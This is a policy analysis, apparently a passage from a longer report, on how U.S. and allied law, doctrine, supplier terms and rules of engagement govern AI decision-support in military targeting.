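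A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that hasty changes could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host American forces. After such an incident, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights, so an enemy might try to provoke one by manipulating a poorly tested system. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems. The directive would cover decision-support systems only if its scope were expanded.

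### What Congress has proposed

The House Armed Services Committee dealt most directly with which systems should be covered. Its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this includes operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommendations to attack. Maven would clearly be covered. But the House text leaves most of the guidelines' content to the Pentagon, and Arms Control Today describes it as less specific and more deferential than the Senate's.

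The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defense bill would turn much of the existing directive into law, including the senior review. It would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a requirement that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for language of this kind. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

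Two separate Senate bills go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. It would create a category of "high-consequence" applications, which would include AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. An official at the level of under secretary or above would have to approve each such application in writing before forces used it in operations. First the Pentagon would need to complete:

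- realistic tests and a legal review
- a written account of the intended missions, known limitations and ways the system can fail
- procedures for overriding the system and for carrying on without it
- logs good enough for an investigation, and continuous monitoring after deployment
- suitable training, doctrine and tactics

Gillibrand's bill would also require the human decision-maker to have training in how the application fails, access to the basis for its recommendations as far as this is technically feasible, and the "practical ability" to pause or override it. An officer who is allowed to reject any target, but has two minutes for a check that takes three hours, lacks that practical ability. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed a new category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill would also ban autonomous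 weapons apart from listed exceptions, most of them defensive, which is much stricter than Directive 3000.09.

Senator Adam Schiff's S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, followed on 8 June. It applies to systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", which seems to describe Maven, but only if they are also autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. The bill defines an autonomous weapon system more broadly than the directive does, as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets rather than "select and engage" them. A separate program that passes its recommendations to a person could still fall outside the bill, because the definition begins with the words "a weapon system".

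Where it does apply, Schiff's bill sets stricter requirements for the user's screen than the directive does. The system would have to tell operators, in real time or close to it, about the quality and sufficiency of the data it relied on. That could reveal that an image was two years old. Under the directive, a green light showing that the software is running might count as "transparent feedback on system status". Tests could examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation, though the bill sets no minimum time. A drone that lost its radio link could not select and engage new targets by itself, but it could apparently continue towards one that its operator had already chosen.

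The bill would also make one "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. This would prevent an officer from blaming the software. But the commander would be the highest-ranking officer in the chain with authority over the system, and in a campaign with a thousand strikes on its first day, that person could not examine most of the targets. Holding that commander accountable helps only if they have set limits that staff lower down can follow.

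None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The published texts of S. 4656 and S. 4697 record no step beyond referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The committee based its own text mainly on a third bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The committee's announcement does not list the AI provisions that survived the negotiations.

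### Would legal limits loosen fast enough?

Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, made the case for oversight to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. AI may consider the same factors, but a commander can hardly see how it weighed them. Clark said planners in the Iran war were asking software what to attack, what to attack it with and how to arrange the attack. If a program takes over several of these jobs, the arguments between the people who did them also end, even if no rule changes.

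Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agrees that targeting software needs congressional oversight, but he expects that lawmakers will find it hard to loosen restrictions in time as the tools improve. His worry is reasonable because more than ten years passed between the two editions of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change without a vote, and a statute is harder to amend. For example, a rule that required two analysts to confirm every detection might protect civilians in 2026 but waste scarce analysts' time a few years later, if the software had become more accurate than either of them.

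Rules that name a technique or a number are the most likely to become outdated. Requirements to keep logs, record known limitations and test a system under realistic conditions should remain workable, because better software can meet them more easily. They also produce the evidence that would justify relaxing other limits. The Gillibrand bill mostly takes this approach. The House text gives the Pentagon more room to adapt, but it also lets the Pentagon write its own limits, even though Congress wants to restrain how fast it moves.

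Any of these rules would need people to apply them. The Senate committee would give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that one aim is to make up for a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. The Senate committee's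 bill would do so, though the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass. In the Senate version, the command would also develop doctrine, so the organisation under pressure to field drones quickly would help write the guidance for using them.

### Other countries and the United Nations

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 has a wider scope than the American directive. It governs AI across defence, from office software to weapons, including tools that recommend targets but don't fire. It requires projects to assess ethical risks and puts senior officers in each part of the department in charge of responsible AI. It calls for "appropriate human oversight", which is as open to interpretation as the American phrase and gives users little more guidance on how to check a particular output.

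In a paper submitted to UN talks in 2019, Australia described human control as something a force builds up in stages, from legal review and design through training and rules of engagement to assessment after use. This description is useful because control involves more than the moment when somebody presses a button. It also means that a weak stage can go unnoticed if everyone relies on the others. In 2023 Australia, Britain, the United States and four other countries proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons, based on existing humanitarian law, which again did not cover decision support.

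China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for human control over weapon systems. A 2022 Chinese paper describes unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal, operate without human control at any point in the mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can evolve by learning. Hardly any weapon meets all five conditions, so a ban based on them would barely restrict states. The description also does not cover software that proposes a target to an officer.

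In April 2024, after press reports about the Lavender system, the Israel Defense Forces issued a statement about their use of AI for decision support. They denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. They said their information systems were tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own restrictions. As described, this duty is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09 because it requires a separate examination of each target. The orders are not public, so outsiders cannot see how much evidence an analyst needs or how long a check should take.

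At the United Nations, government experts have discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Tan attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement about what such weapons are. General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, started a separate process on military AI more broadly, which would cover decision support, with informal exchanges among states in Geneva in 2026. This process is unlikely to create duties for targeting officers soon, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind states and the exchanges are not treaty negotiations.

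### When an ally's software recommends the target

Suppose an American headquarters runs Maven and sends a proposed target to a British unit. The British officers who decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They cannot pass that duty to the Americans, even if an American officer has signed the proposal. Britain and Australia have joined Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty. The United States has not, though it accepts a duty to take precautions. Allies in the same operation may work under somewhat different legal rules as well as different national policies.

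An ally proposing a target may give the officers coordinates and a short description but withhold the image, the intercepted call or the confidence score because these would reveal a secret source. The British unit may not know that AI produced the proposal, in which case nobody applies the British rules on AI. The unit can ask for the underlying material, send its own drone to look or decline the target. Declining takes the least effort but may be the hardest option politically.

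The label given to a detection can change who checks it. In Ukraine, the Americans called a detection a "point of interest" and left the Ukrainians to decide whether to treat it as a target. This division is sensible if both sides understand it. But if the sender expects the recipient to verify the object, and the recipient assumes that a well-equipped ally has already checked it, nobody verifies it. The sending state may still be responsible in some cases, because international law also forbids a state to knowingly help another commit an unlawful act.

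Allies can deal with much of this in advance by agreement. The agreement could require each proposal to state whether software generated it, when the newest image was taken, and which checks a person has made. Stating these facts need not reveal the source.

### Suppliers' limits on use

Companies add their own rules through contracts and usage policies. A supplier's terms may therefore forbid something that the law, the directive and the rules of engagement allow an officer to do. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was about who should make the final decision in that case.

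Anthropic defended its limit on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. It defended its limit on domestic mass surveillance by arguing that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could infer from data the government can buy. The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what it may do, and that officials accountable to the public should decide among lawful uses. On this view, a commander cannot plan an operation around a private company's reading of its contract.

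Both sides have a point, though their arguments partly address different questions. A developer often knows best where its model fails, so there is good reason to listen to its warnings about reliability. That does not mean the developer should decide military policy, and one company's limits stop applying when the customer changes supplier. The Pentagon's reliance on existing law is weakest where that law is vague or does not cover the use in question. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum that followed only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

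Anthropic's two limits were the best-known private restrictions on military AI. Like Directive 3000.09, they did not cover decision support. Staff could therefore use Claude within Maven to help prepare strikes on Iran without breaching either limit, provided that people chose the targets.

The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

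The prohibition clearly covers a remote switch that would let a supplier shut down a model during a war. A contract that forbids a use is different, because the software keeps working if the customer ignores the term. A model trained to refuse certain requests falls between these cases, because nobody switches it off but the refusal still prevents a use. The memorandum does not say how agencies should treat these refusals.

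The bar helps a headquarters because a model its staff have trained on should not vanish or start behaving differently halfway through an operation. It also makes defects harder to deal with. If a supplier discovers that its latest version mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers, it cannot withdraw that version from a military network until someone in government approves the change. Until then, the people using the model need a warning.

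The Gillibrand bill would create part of that channel. Suppliers of the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report thefts, intrusions or tampering with training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or dangerous behaviour that they had not already disclosed. Most of the listed incidents concern security. Suppliers would have to report an ordinary fall in accuracy, such as a model that stops recognising lorries after the first snow, only if it posed a significant risk to military operations.

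## How is targeting doctrine written, and what does it say about AI?

Directive 3000.09 gives little guidance to people who use targeting software, so they rely mainly on doctrine for how a detection becomes an approved target. Revising American joint doctrine takes most of a year, and the rules for writing it require the text to be based on what forces can already do. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which reportedly describes a future in which AI starts actions by itself while people monitor it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the text. On 1 May the Air Force released its own new targeting publication and summarised the changes without mentioning AI.

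### Revising a joint publication

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (November 2025) sets a notional 300 days for a full revision of a doctrine publication, such as the one on targeting. The Joint Staff's doctrine division runs the schedule. A lead agent, which might be one of the armed services or a regional command, writes most of the text. A sponsor, usually one of the Joint Staff's directorates, makes sure the text fits the Chairman's policies.

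Before the 300 days begin, these offices assess the current edition. They can compare it with exercises, experiments, lessons from operations and commanders' plans. They then decide what needs to change and draw up a table of contents. This stage matters for AI because if nobody asks for a passage on decision-support software then, someone will have to argue for adding it later, when the draft already has a structure.

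The division next writes a program directive, which sets the scope, chapter outline and deadlines. The 300 days start when the division sends the directive out for 28 days of comment. After a working group reviews the comments, the head of the doctrine branch signs the directive, and the writing team has 90 days to produce a draft.

Coordination takes about 120 days. For the first 60, the services, commands and other interested agencies comment on the draft and grade each comment by importance. A "critical" comment means that the organisation will not agree to the text unless the drafters deal with it. Acceptable grounds include a possible breach of the law of war, wording that might contribute to friendly fire, and omission of an operationally significant topic. A regional command could object on the ground of omission if a targeting draft left out AI. The objection would need a memo from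 a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank, and without one it would drop to the next grade down.

A working group then resolves the comments, mostly by consensus. If a member asks for a vote, each service, each combatant command, the National Guard Bureau and the Joint Staff get one vote. Combat support agencies, including the one that analyses satellite imagery for the armed forces, can join the discussion but normally cannot vote. Voting members who are absent count as agreeing unless they have objected in writing. A member who loses can appeal, ultimately to the Joint Chiefs.

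Having many reviewers should catch errors and make it harder for one office to write the software it favours into doctrine. But the need for consensus probably also makes the wording more general. Everyone can accept a statement that commanders remain responsible for their decisions, but if a sentence advises analysts to open the original image before they forward a target, any command that lacks the staff to do so will object.

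Finally, editors prepare a clean text, the Chairman's lawyers review it, and the sponsoring directorate approves it. The Joint Staff's director for joint force development signs most publications on the Chairman's behalf. The initial assessment falls outside the 300 days, and the legal review and signature seem to as well, so the whole process takes more than 300 days. The manual's template for a program directive allows five months for the draft, but the timetable allows three.

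### Faster changes

Small changes can be made faster. A 100-day change updates part of a publication, for example by correcting a misleading passage, revising a procedure or adding an appendix. The authors have 30 days to write it, and reviewers have 30 days to comment on only the affected pages. A new appendix on checking AI-generated targets could plausibly be added this way.

A general or an official of similar rank must request an urgent change. The grounds include a danger to personnel, a limitation that harms operations, and new guidance from senior leaders. The doctrine division has seven working days to accept or refuse. It normally allows 14 days for a draft and three working days for comments, and it must hold a working group within ten working days after that. These steps take about six weeks, not counting the final approval. If a force found that its software regularly confused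 ambulances with troop carriers, units would need a warning the same day, so doctrine would be the wrong place for it. An urgent change would suit a more lasting lesson, such as advising staff never to treat a program's confidence score as a second source.

The Joint Staff can also issue a doctrine note, which temporarily fills a gap in doctrine and normally takes 100 days to write. Any member of the doctrine community can propose one with the backing of a colonel or equivalent, though the voting members normally decide on proposals at a conference held about twice a year. A note can describe emerging practice, but it is "neither authoritative nor approved doctrine". A commander can therefore ignore it without the justification that departing from doctrine would require. The division reviews each note every year, and its content can then move into a full publication.

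### Existing capabilities and "futures" chapters

Joint doctrine is based on "extant capabilities", meaning what forces can do now, and on best practices and validated lessons from operations, training and experiments. If doctrine described a tool still in development, units might train for procedures the finished tool could not support, or drop an older method they still needed.

The same principle delays guidance on new software, because forces must first receive and use a tool, and then somebody must collect and validate what they learned. The Maven Smart System has been in use for years, so a missing capability cannot explain any lack of doctrine on checking its output. The lessons may be missing or disputed, or nobody may have added them to a publication's table of contents.

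The November 2025 manual introduced "futures" chapters and appendices, which cover emerging practices and possible future challenges. They let authors discuss AI that forces do not yet have without implying that it is in service. But they also put forecasts in the same document as current guidance, so a reader could mistake a forecast for an instruction. A commander who is keen on automation might use that misreading to justify it.

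Doctrine writers are also supposed to use words such as "must", "shall" and "will" as little as possible, which suits publications that commanders apply with judgement. Even a good doctrinal passage on AI would therefore probably only recommend a check, and any requirement would have to come from a binding document.

### Vetting and validation

Doctrine already has checks for any proposed target, whether an analyst or a program found it. Under the 2018 joint publication on targeting, staff vet a target by assessing whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. They validate it by confirming that it meets the commander's objectives and guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A separate instruction on target development standards, from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, specifies what a target's file must contain.

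Suppose software flags a warehouse as an ammunition store because lorries visit it every night. The file must state the building's identity, exact location and description, what it does for the enemy, and what attacking it should achieve. In vetting, staff check these statements, including whether this is the building mentioned in an intercepted call and whether the lorries carry shells or food. They also consider what intelligence they would lose by destroying it, since watching it may lead them to other stores. If the warehouse passes, staff decide in validation whether destroying it would help the campaign and whether attacking it is lawful and permitted. A real ammunition store can pass vetting but fail validation because the commander wants to capture it intact.

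An earlier edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the characteristics of a target into physical, functional, cognitive, environmental and temporal. Computer vision mostly supplies physical ones, such as the shape of a roof or the number of vehicles outside. Function is often impossible to observe directly, and the publication warns that judging it can involve speculation and a good deal of reasoning. A program that is excellent at recognising lorries may therefore still give staff a poor idea of what a warehouse is for.

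Vetting also becomes harder when software has already combined several sources. Suppose the program flagged the warehouse because of a satellite image and an intercepted call. Looking up both helps an analyst see where the recommendation came from, but doesn't independently confirm it. For that, the analyst needs evidence the program did not use, and can only look for it if the display lists the program's sources.

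The Air Force publication states that no potential target is important "merely because it exists", and that targeting cut off from the commander's objectives turns into "target servicing", which means matching available weapons to whatever targets turn up. The passage is not about AI, but it applies well to a program that can propose hundreds of buildings in a shift, because it implies that the number of targets a system finds is a poor measure of its value.

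### The April 2026 revision

Bloomberg reported the new joint targeting doctrine on 25 June 2026. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a technology company's blog, quotes the central phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a change from present practice, in which a person makes the decision. Another secondhand account, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), reports the doctrine's reasoning that the pace of future fighting and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to start using fully autonomous systems. Life.ru is a state-funded Russian tabloid, and its quotations are translations, so they are a guide to the document's meaning but not its wording.

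The meaning of "actions" matters because an AI system can initiate one by sending a drone to look more closely at a suspicious convoy or by launching a missile at it. The surveillance raises few legal questions, while the missile launch would normally need senior review under Directive 3000.09. Doctrine cannot waive that review, because department policy ranks above doctrine. Conflict with that policy is one of the accepted grounds for a critical comment on draft doctrine.

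Wondrasek concludes that the sentence ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. That assumption was already wrong for some defensive weapons, such as the Patriot in its auto-fire mode. The joint publication on targeting, which also covers offensive operations, seems to be new in anticipating the same arrangement more widely. The conditional wording that Life.ru reports would fit a chapter about the future, though none of the published accounts places the passage in one. The passage is a forecast if it appears in such a chapter, but staff could more reasonably read it as something to plan for if it is in the main text.

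Officials have insisted that people make the decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN story carried by the television station KTVZ. Life.ru, citing the Bloomberg report, quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the technology now in use does not select and strike targets by itself and that commanders keep full control. Both officials were describing the present, while the reported passage of the new doctrine concerns the future, so their statements don't contradict it or indicate how long the present arrangement will last.

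The 2026 edition of the joint targeting doctrine is probably restricted but not classified. The November 2025 manual allows publications to be unclassified, controlled unclassified or classified. Staff with an official identity card can read controlled publications on the department's ordinary network, while classified ones go on a separate secret network. The earlier Air Force publication cites joint targeting doctrine with the note "common access card required", meaning that identity card, which suggests the doctrine is in the controlled category. The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, offers an older edition to anyone on its page *Joint Publication (JP) 3-60, Joint Targeting*. None of this proves how the Pentagon has marked the 2026 edition, which could also have a classified appendix.

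Doctrine writers are supposed to put sensitive material in an appendix where possible, partly so that they can release the rest more widely. If the passages on AI set out general principles, the Pentagon could presumably publish them without revealing how any particular system works. Until it does, Congress can ask for the document, but outside experts have only a few phrases to debate.

The timing also suggests that the revision draws little on the 2026 campaign against Iran, which began only weeks before the approval in April. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the changes as the result of years of work and analysis of experience, according to Life.ru. Even under the new 300-day timetable, a revision finished in April would have started around the previous June. Most lessons from the campaign, the largest use of Maven so far, will therefore have to be added in a later change, unless some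 were included at the last minute.

### The Air Force and Army publications

The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) summarises the targeting publication of 1 May. The new edition includes updates from the joint publication, among them 50 revised definitions. It explains more clearly how targets move through the air tasking cycle, the process by which planners assign aircraft to missions. It also adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm, defines "target custody", and treats dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission.

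AI does not appear in that list of changes, although the same newsletter mentions it in connection with countering weapons of mass destruction. A one-paragraph summary is weak evidence about a long publication, and the new edition may well keep or expand the earlier edition's appendix of about two pages, titled "Targeting Automation". But if the new edition had added substantial guidance on checking AI-generated targets, the summary would probably have mentioned it, since it includes changes to terminology.

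The Air Force has put its general guidance on AI in a separate doctrine note, AFDN 25-1. The U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* describes the note as covering both the promise and the risks of machine learning and autonomous systems across the service's missions. A separate note is easier to write and update than a passage in every publication. But targeting officers have to combine its general advice with detailed guidance on targets, and work out for themselves how a model's unreliability should affect the vetting of a target such as a warehouse.

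The Air Force's timetable was also long. A U.S. Air Force list of doctrine tasks gives a deadline of 8 November 2024 for one stage of revising the targeting publication, almost 18 months before the new edition came out. This was probably the revision that led to that edition. If so, some of the joint updates in the May edition may come from earlier joint work rather than from the text approved in April.

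Staff cuts can also leave too few people to carry out a procedure, and this may be true of the new Air Force requirements on civilian harm. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), mentions that the Pentagon has cut its civilian protection offices. If the requirements depend on expertise that those offices supplied, planners now have more duties and fewer people to ask for help.

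The Army's central targeting publication is Field Manual 3-60, which describes targeting as a repeated process in which staff decide what to attack, detect it, deliver the attack and assess the result. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, who works on AI in the Army, cites the manual in *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) to argue against the claim that machines now choose targets on their own. He points out that it makes commanders the final authority for approving targeting activities and accepting risk.

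The rule makes clear who is answerable and rules out a program inheriting a commander's authority, but it doesn't settle how a commander should treat a recommendation. Fecteau worries that people may come to check whether a recommendation fits the model's logic instead of challenging it, and wants doctrine to state that human judgement takes precedence. That would be welcome, but commanders can already reject a recommendation, and what they mainly lack is grounds for doing so. More specific advice would help, such as which kinds of target the software often gets wrong.

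Binding instructions could make such advice a requirement. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), issued on 8 June, is 17 pages long and opens with a notice that compliance is mandatory. It is meant to be consistent with the Air Force's targeting doctrine. If the service wanted every analyst to record the date of the newest image before forwarding a target, it would do better to put the rule in an instruction of this kind than in doctrine, because an inspector could then check whether units obeyed it.

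### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

European forces want to find and strike many more targets, but their targeting documents mostly predate this ambition. Tollast and colleagues quote a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power, argues that the alliance cannot yet handle even hundreds of targets a day. It proposes a full redesign with cloud computing and AI, and predicts that this would raise capacity more than tenfold without more staff.

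In May 2025 the British government announced the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces, according to the UK Defence Journal. British targeting policy is still based on older national documents and NATO's 2021 doctrine, although JSP 936 has added general rules on AI. One senior policymaker told the RUSI researchers that modern targeting policy is "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The researchers think it is too early to be sure. Nobody has yet decided how the finished system will divide the work, and its future users disagree about how their jobs will change.

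Their description of a war with Russia explains the demand for automation. A single Russian combined arms army would present thousands of possible targets over thousands of square kilometres, including 170 drone crews. Radio direction-finding can detect dozens of transmitters at once, but it becomes less accurate at long range, and the enemy can set up false transmitters. Unless the target is in an empty area, staff will often need a drone or satellite to confirm what is there, and every other headquarters will want the same drone. Software that assigns sensors automatically could save time, but it could also send them to look at decoys.

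The same network could also let a drone investigate something that a satellite had detected and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit. Tollast and colleagues note that this would take people out of the sequence. It would also bypass the discussions between staffs on which current doctrine relies. Those discussions are slow, but they let staff point out that friendly forces use the same mobile phone mast as the enemy, or that a brigade is firing its long-range missiles at drone crews when a railway bridge is a more important target.

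Slides the programme's team showed to industry in March 2026 include the principle "automation by default, human by exception". British policy on AI, by contrast, calls for human involvement appropriate to the context. The two are compatible if somebody defines the exceptions well. A rule could, for instance, let software track a radar by itself but require a person for anything within a certain distance of a town. Without such a rule, the people who configure the software would in effect decide where human judgement is needed.

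Another principle in the slides is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that this misunderstands what safeguards are for, because every review takes time. They are right that a strike with a legal review cannot be faster than one without, but the principle makes more sense as a comparison with today's reviews. A program can check coordinates against a no-strike list in a second, which is faster than an officer can look them up. The principle becomes a problem when a safeguard cannot be automated, such as a lawyer's view on whether the expected harm is excessive, and staff come under pressure to drop it because it slows them down.

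Several practitioners told the researchers that they doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, since Britain's enemies would not observe them. The study relies heavily on such conversations, so it cannot show how common this view is. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, which all sell digital or defence systems, helped to fund it. If anything, this makes its criticisms more credible, because they reflect poorly on the market the sponsors sell in.

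The study finds that delegation may need to change even where written policy is adequate. In the campaigns against terrorist groups after 2001, British ministers and senior commanders became used to following individual strikes closely, which they could do when planning took weeks. If there were hundreds of strikes a day and communications were unreliable, junior commanders would have to approve most attacks on targets that appear unexpectedly. Existing procedures allow this, but according to Tollast and colleagues, ministers will have to tolerate more risk or set more precise limits in advance. An official told them that ministers now have to answer for a strike almost at once because pictures appear on social media, which may make ministers less willing to delegate.

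Australia has made more progress on drafting principles for military AI than on telling units what to do. An article on The Cove notes that the Australian Defence AI Policy of March 2026 does not yet define an operational standard and that a review of doctrine is still under way. It describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide whether to follow a recommendation from software that the commander did not build and cannot fully audit. According to the article, there is only a short time to prepare junior leaders and commanders for such decisions. Units could use that time to write their own checklists and find out which checks they can complete in ninety seconds. But a unit cannot give itself more time to decide if a higher headquarters has set the pace, and it cannot change anyone else's authority to fire.

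## How can rules of engagement govern an AI tool?

Unlike a unit's checklist, rules of engagement determine who may authorise an attack, and commanders can amend them during an operation. Tobias Vestner, who heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that this makes them well suited to controlling military AI. He is largely right about the decision to act on a machine's recommendation. Rules of engagement have much less influence on the analysis behind the recommendation, and they cannot make up for a tool that its users do not understand.

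### How staff write and change the rules

Armed forces keep most of their rules secret, so outsiders learn how the process works mainly from training guides, such as the US Naval War College's *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*. Officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote another, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009). It lists numbered rules to choose from, with blanks to fill in. Rule 30 A, for example, permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within a specified area. Series 31 rules cover how troops must identify a target before they use force. Troops might have to see the target themselves, or identify it by a set number of means from a list that includes thermal imaging and intercepted signals.

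Operations officers normally lead the drafting, with legal and policy advisers. They analyse the mission, list its tasks, choose the rules that every operation needs and add others for the setting, such as air or land. They then check that the force could carry out each task under these rules before submitting them for approval. They can also "retain" a rule, meaning it stays dormant until a named commander activates it.

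In the Sanremo handbook's worked example, a naval force is enforcing UN sanctions on a country called Alpha. Its commander requests two new rules. One would allow force against anyone who interferes with the mission, and the other would let ships enter the territorial sea of a neighbour, Bravo, where smugglers are operating. The superior headquarters grants the first but refuses the second on political grounds, because the UN Secretary-General is about to take diplomatic action.

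Rules of engagement may also set limits for operational reasons. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) explains that a rule may withhold a particular weapon or restrict operations to avoid provoking an escalation. No rule may permit an attack that the law of armed conflict forbids, but rules may be stricter than the law, for instance by banning any strike that staff expect to harm any civilians.

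American commanders at any level can request a change to the rules of engagement. The request goes up the chain of command, where any headquarters can refuse it. The Army handbook advises commanders to explain why the existing rules do not suit the mission, for example because the people who wrote them could not have foreseen it. The same argument might well apply to software that has started to rank targets. In the Sanremo system, every message lists all the rules in force, so a unit needs only the latest message. Mistakes are still possible. The handbook's sample reply begins by approving rule 20 C, although the commander had asked for 20 D.

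The two handbooks differ on actions that no rule covers. Under the Sanremo approach, commanders must assume that they may not take such actions, except in self-defence. American commanders may generally use any weapon or tactic they have unless a superior has restricted it, so a targeting cell is presumably free to use AI if its rules never mention it. The American standing rules, which are the basis for the rules for particular operations, date from June 2005 and were still current when the Army handbook came out in 2020. A commander who wants to be stricter than rules approved by the defence secretary must notify the secretary, which may discourage some from trying.

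### Vestner's case

In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Vestner writes that international law gives no specific guidance on military AI, and that national principles have to become instructions before they can guide anyone. These instructions should be "holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible", and he thinks rules of engagement already are. They combine political, military and legal considerations, and could include ethical ones. Staff can write different rules for a system that manages health care and one that helps choose targets, tailor them to one mission, and specify which commander may change which limit as events develop.

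A rule of engagement could confine an AI system to one zone or to a list of tasks. It could require operators to report unexpected events to a superior, or commanders to seek legal advice. It could also require a new legal review if an algorithm develops a feature that raises new legal questions. Vestner's *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that engineers could program such limits into the system, and suggests model rules for AI used in targeting. Staff then don't have to remember the edge of a zone, because the software cannot propose anything beyond it. But if a commander moves the boundary, somebody has to update the software at the same time, or the staff will be working with two different zones.

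The main advantage of rules of engagement over doctrine is speed, because a single message can change them for a whole force. Cole and colleagues note that the rules are orders in some countries and guidance in others, but Vestner does not base his case on their being binding.

Rules of engagement that can be tightened quickly can also be loosened quickly. On 2 March 2026, two days after the campaign against Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", according to Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026). In a transcript on the website Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, he calls the rules "bold, precise and designed to unleash American power, not shackle it". A requirement to confirm every AI-recommended target from a second source might not last long under a defense secretary with that attitude.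 The rules are secret, so the public cannot tell whether they mention AI.

### What the rules cannot do

Militaries have good reasons for secrecy. If an enemy knew that its opponent needed a senior general's approval to strike within 500 metres of a village, it would park its launchers there. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the limits are sensible. In November 2026, eight months after the Iran campaign began, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still listed questions for legislators to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. If rules of engagement became the main control on AI, many of the answers would be classified. A force could reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of condition it uses without the numbers. For example, it could confirm that it sets a maximum age for images without disclosing that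 maximum.

Staff also need to know enough about an AI tool to follow the rules for using it. A commander can order them to use a program only where it is reliable, but if nobody has tested it in snow, they cannot tell whether the order allows them to use it there.

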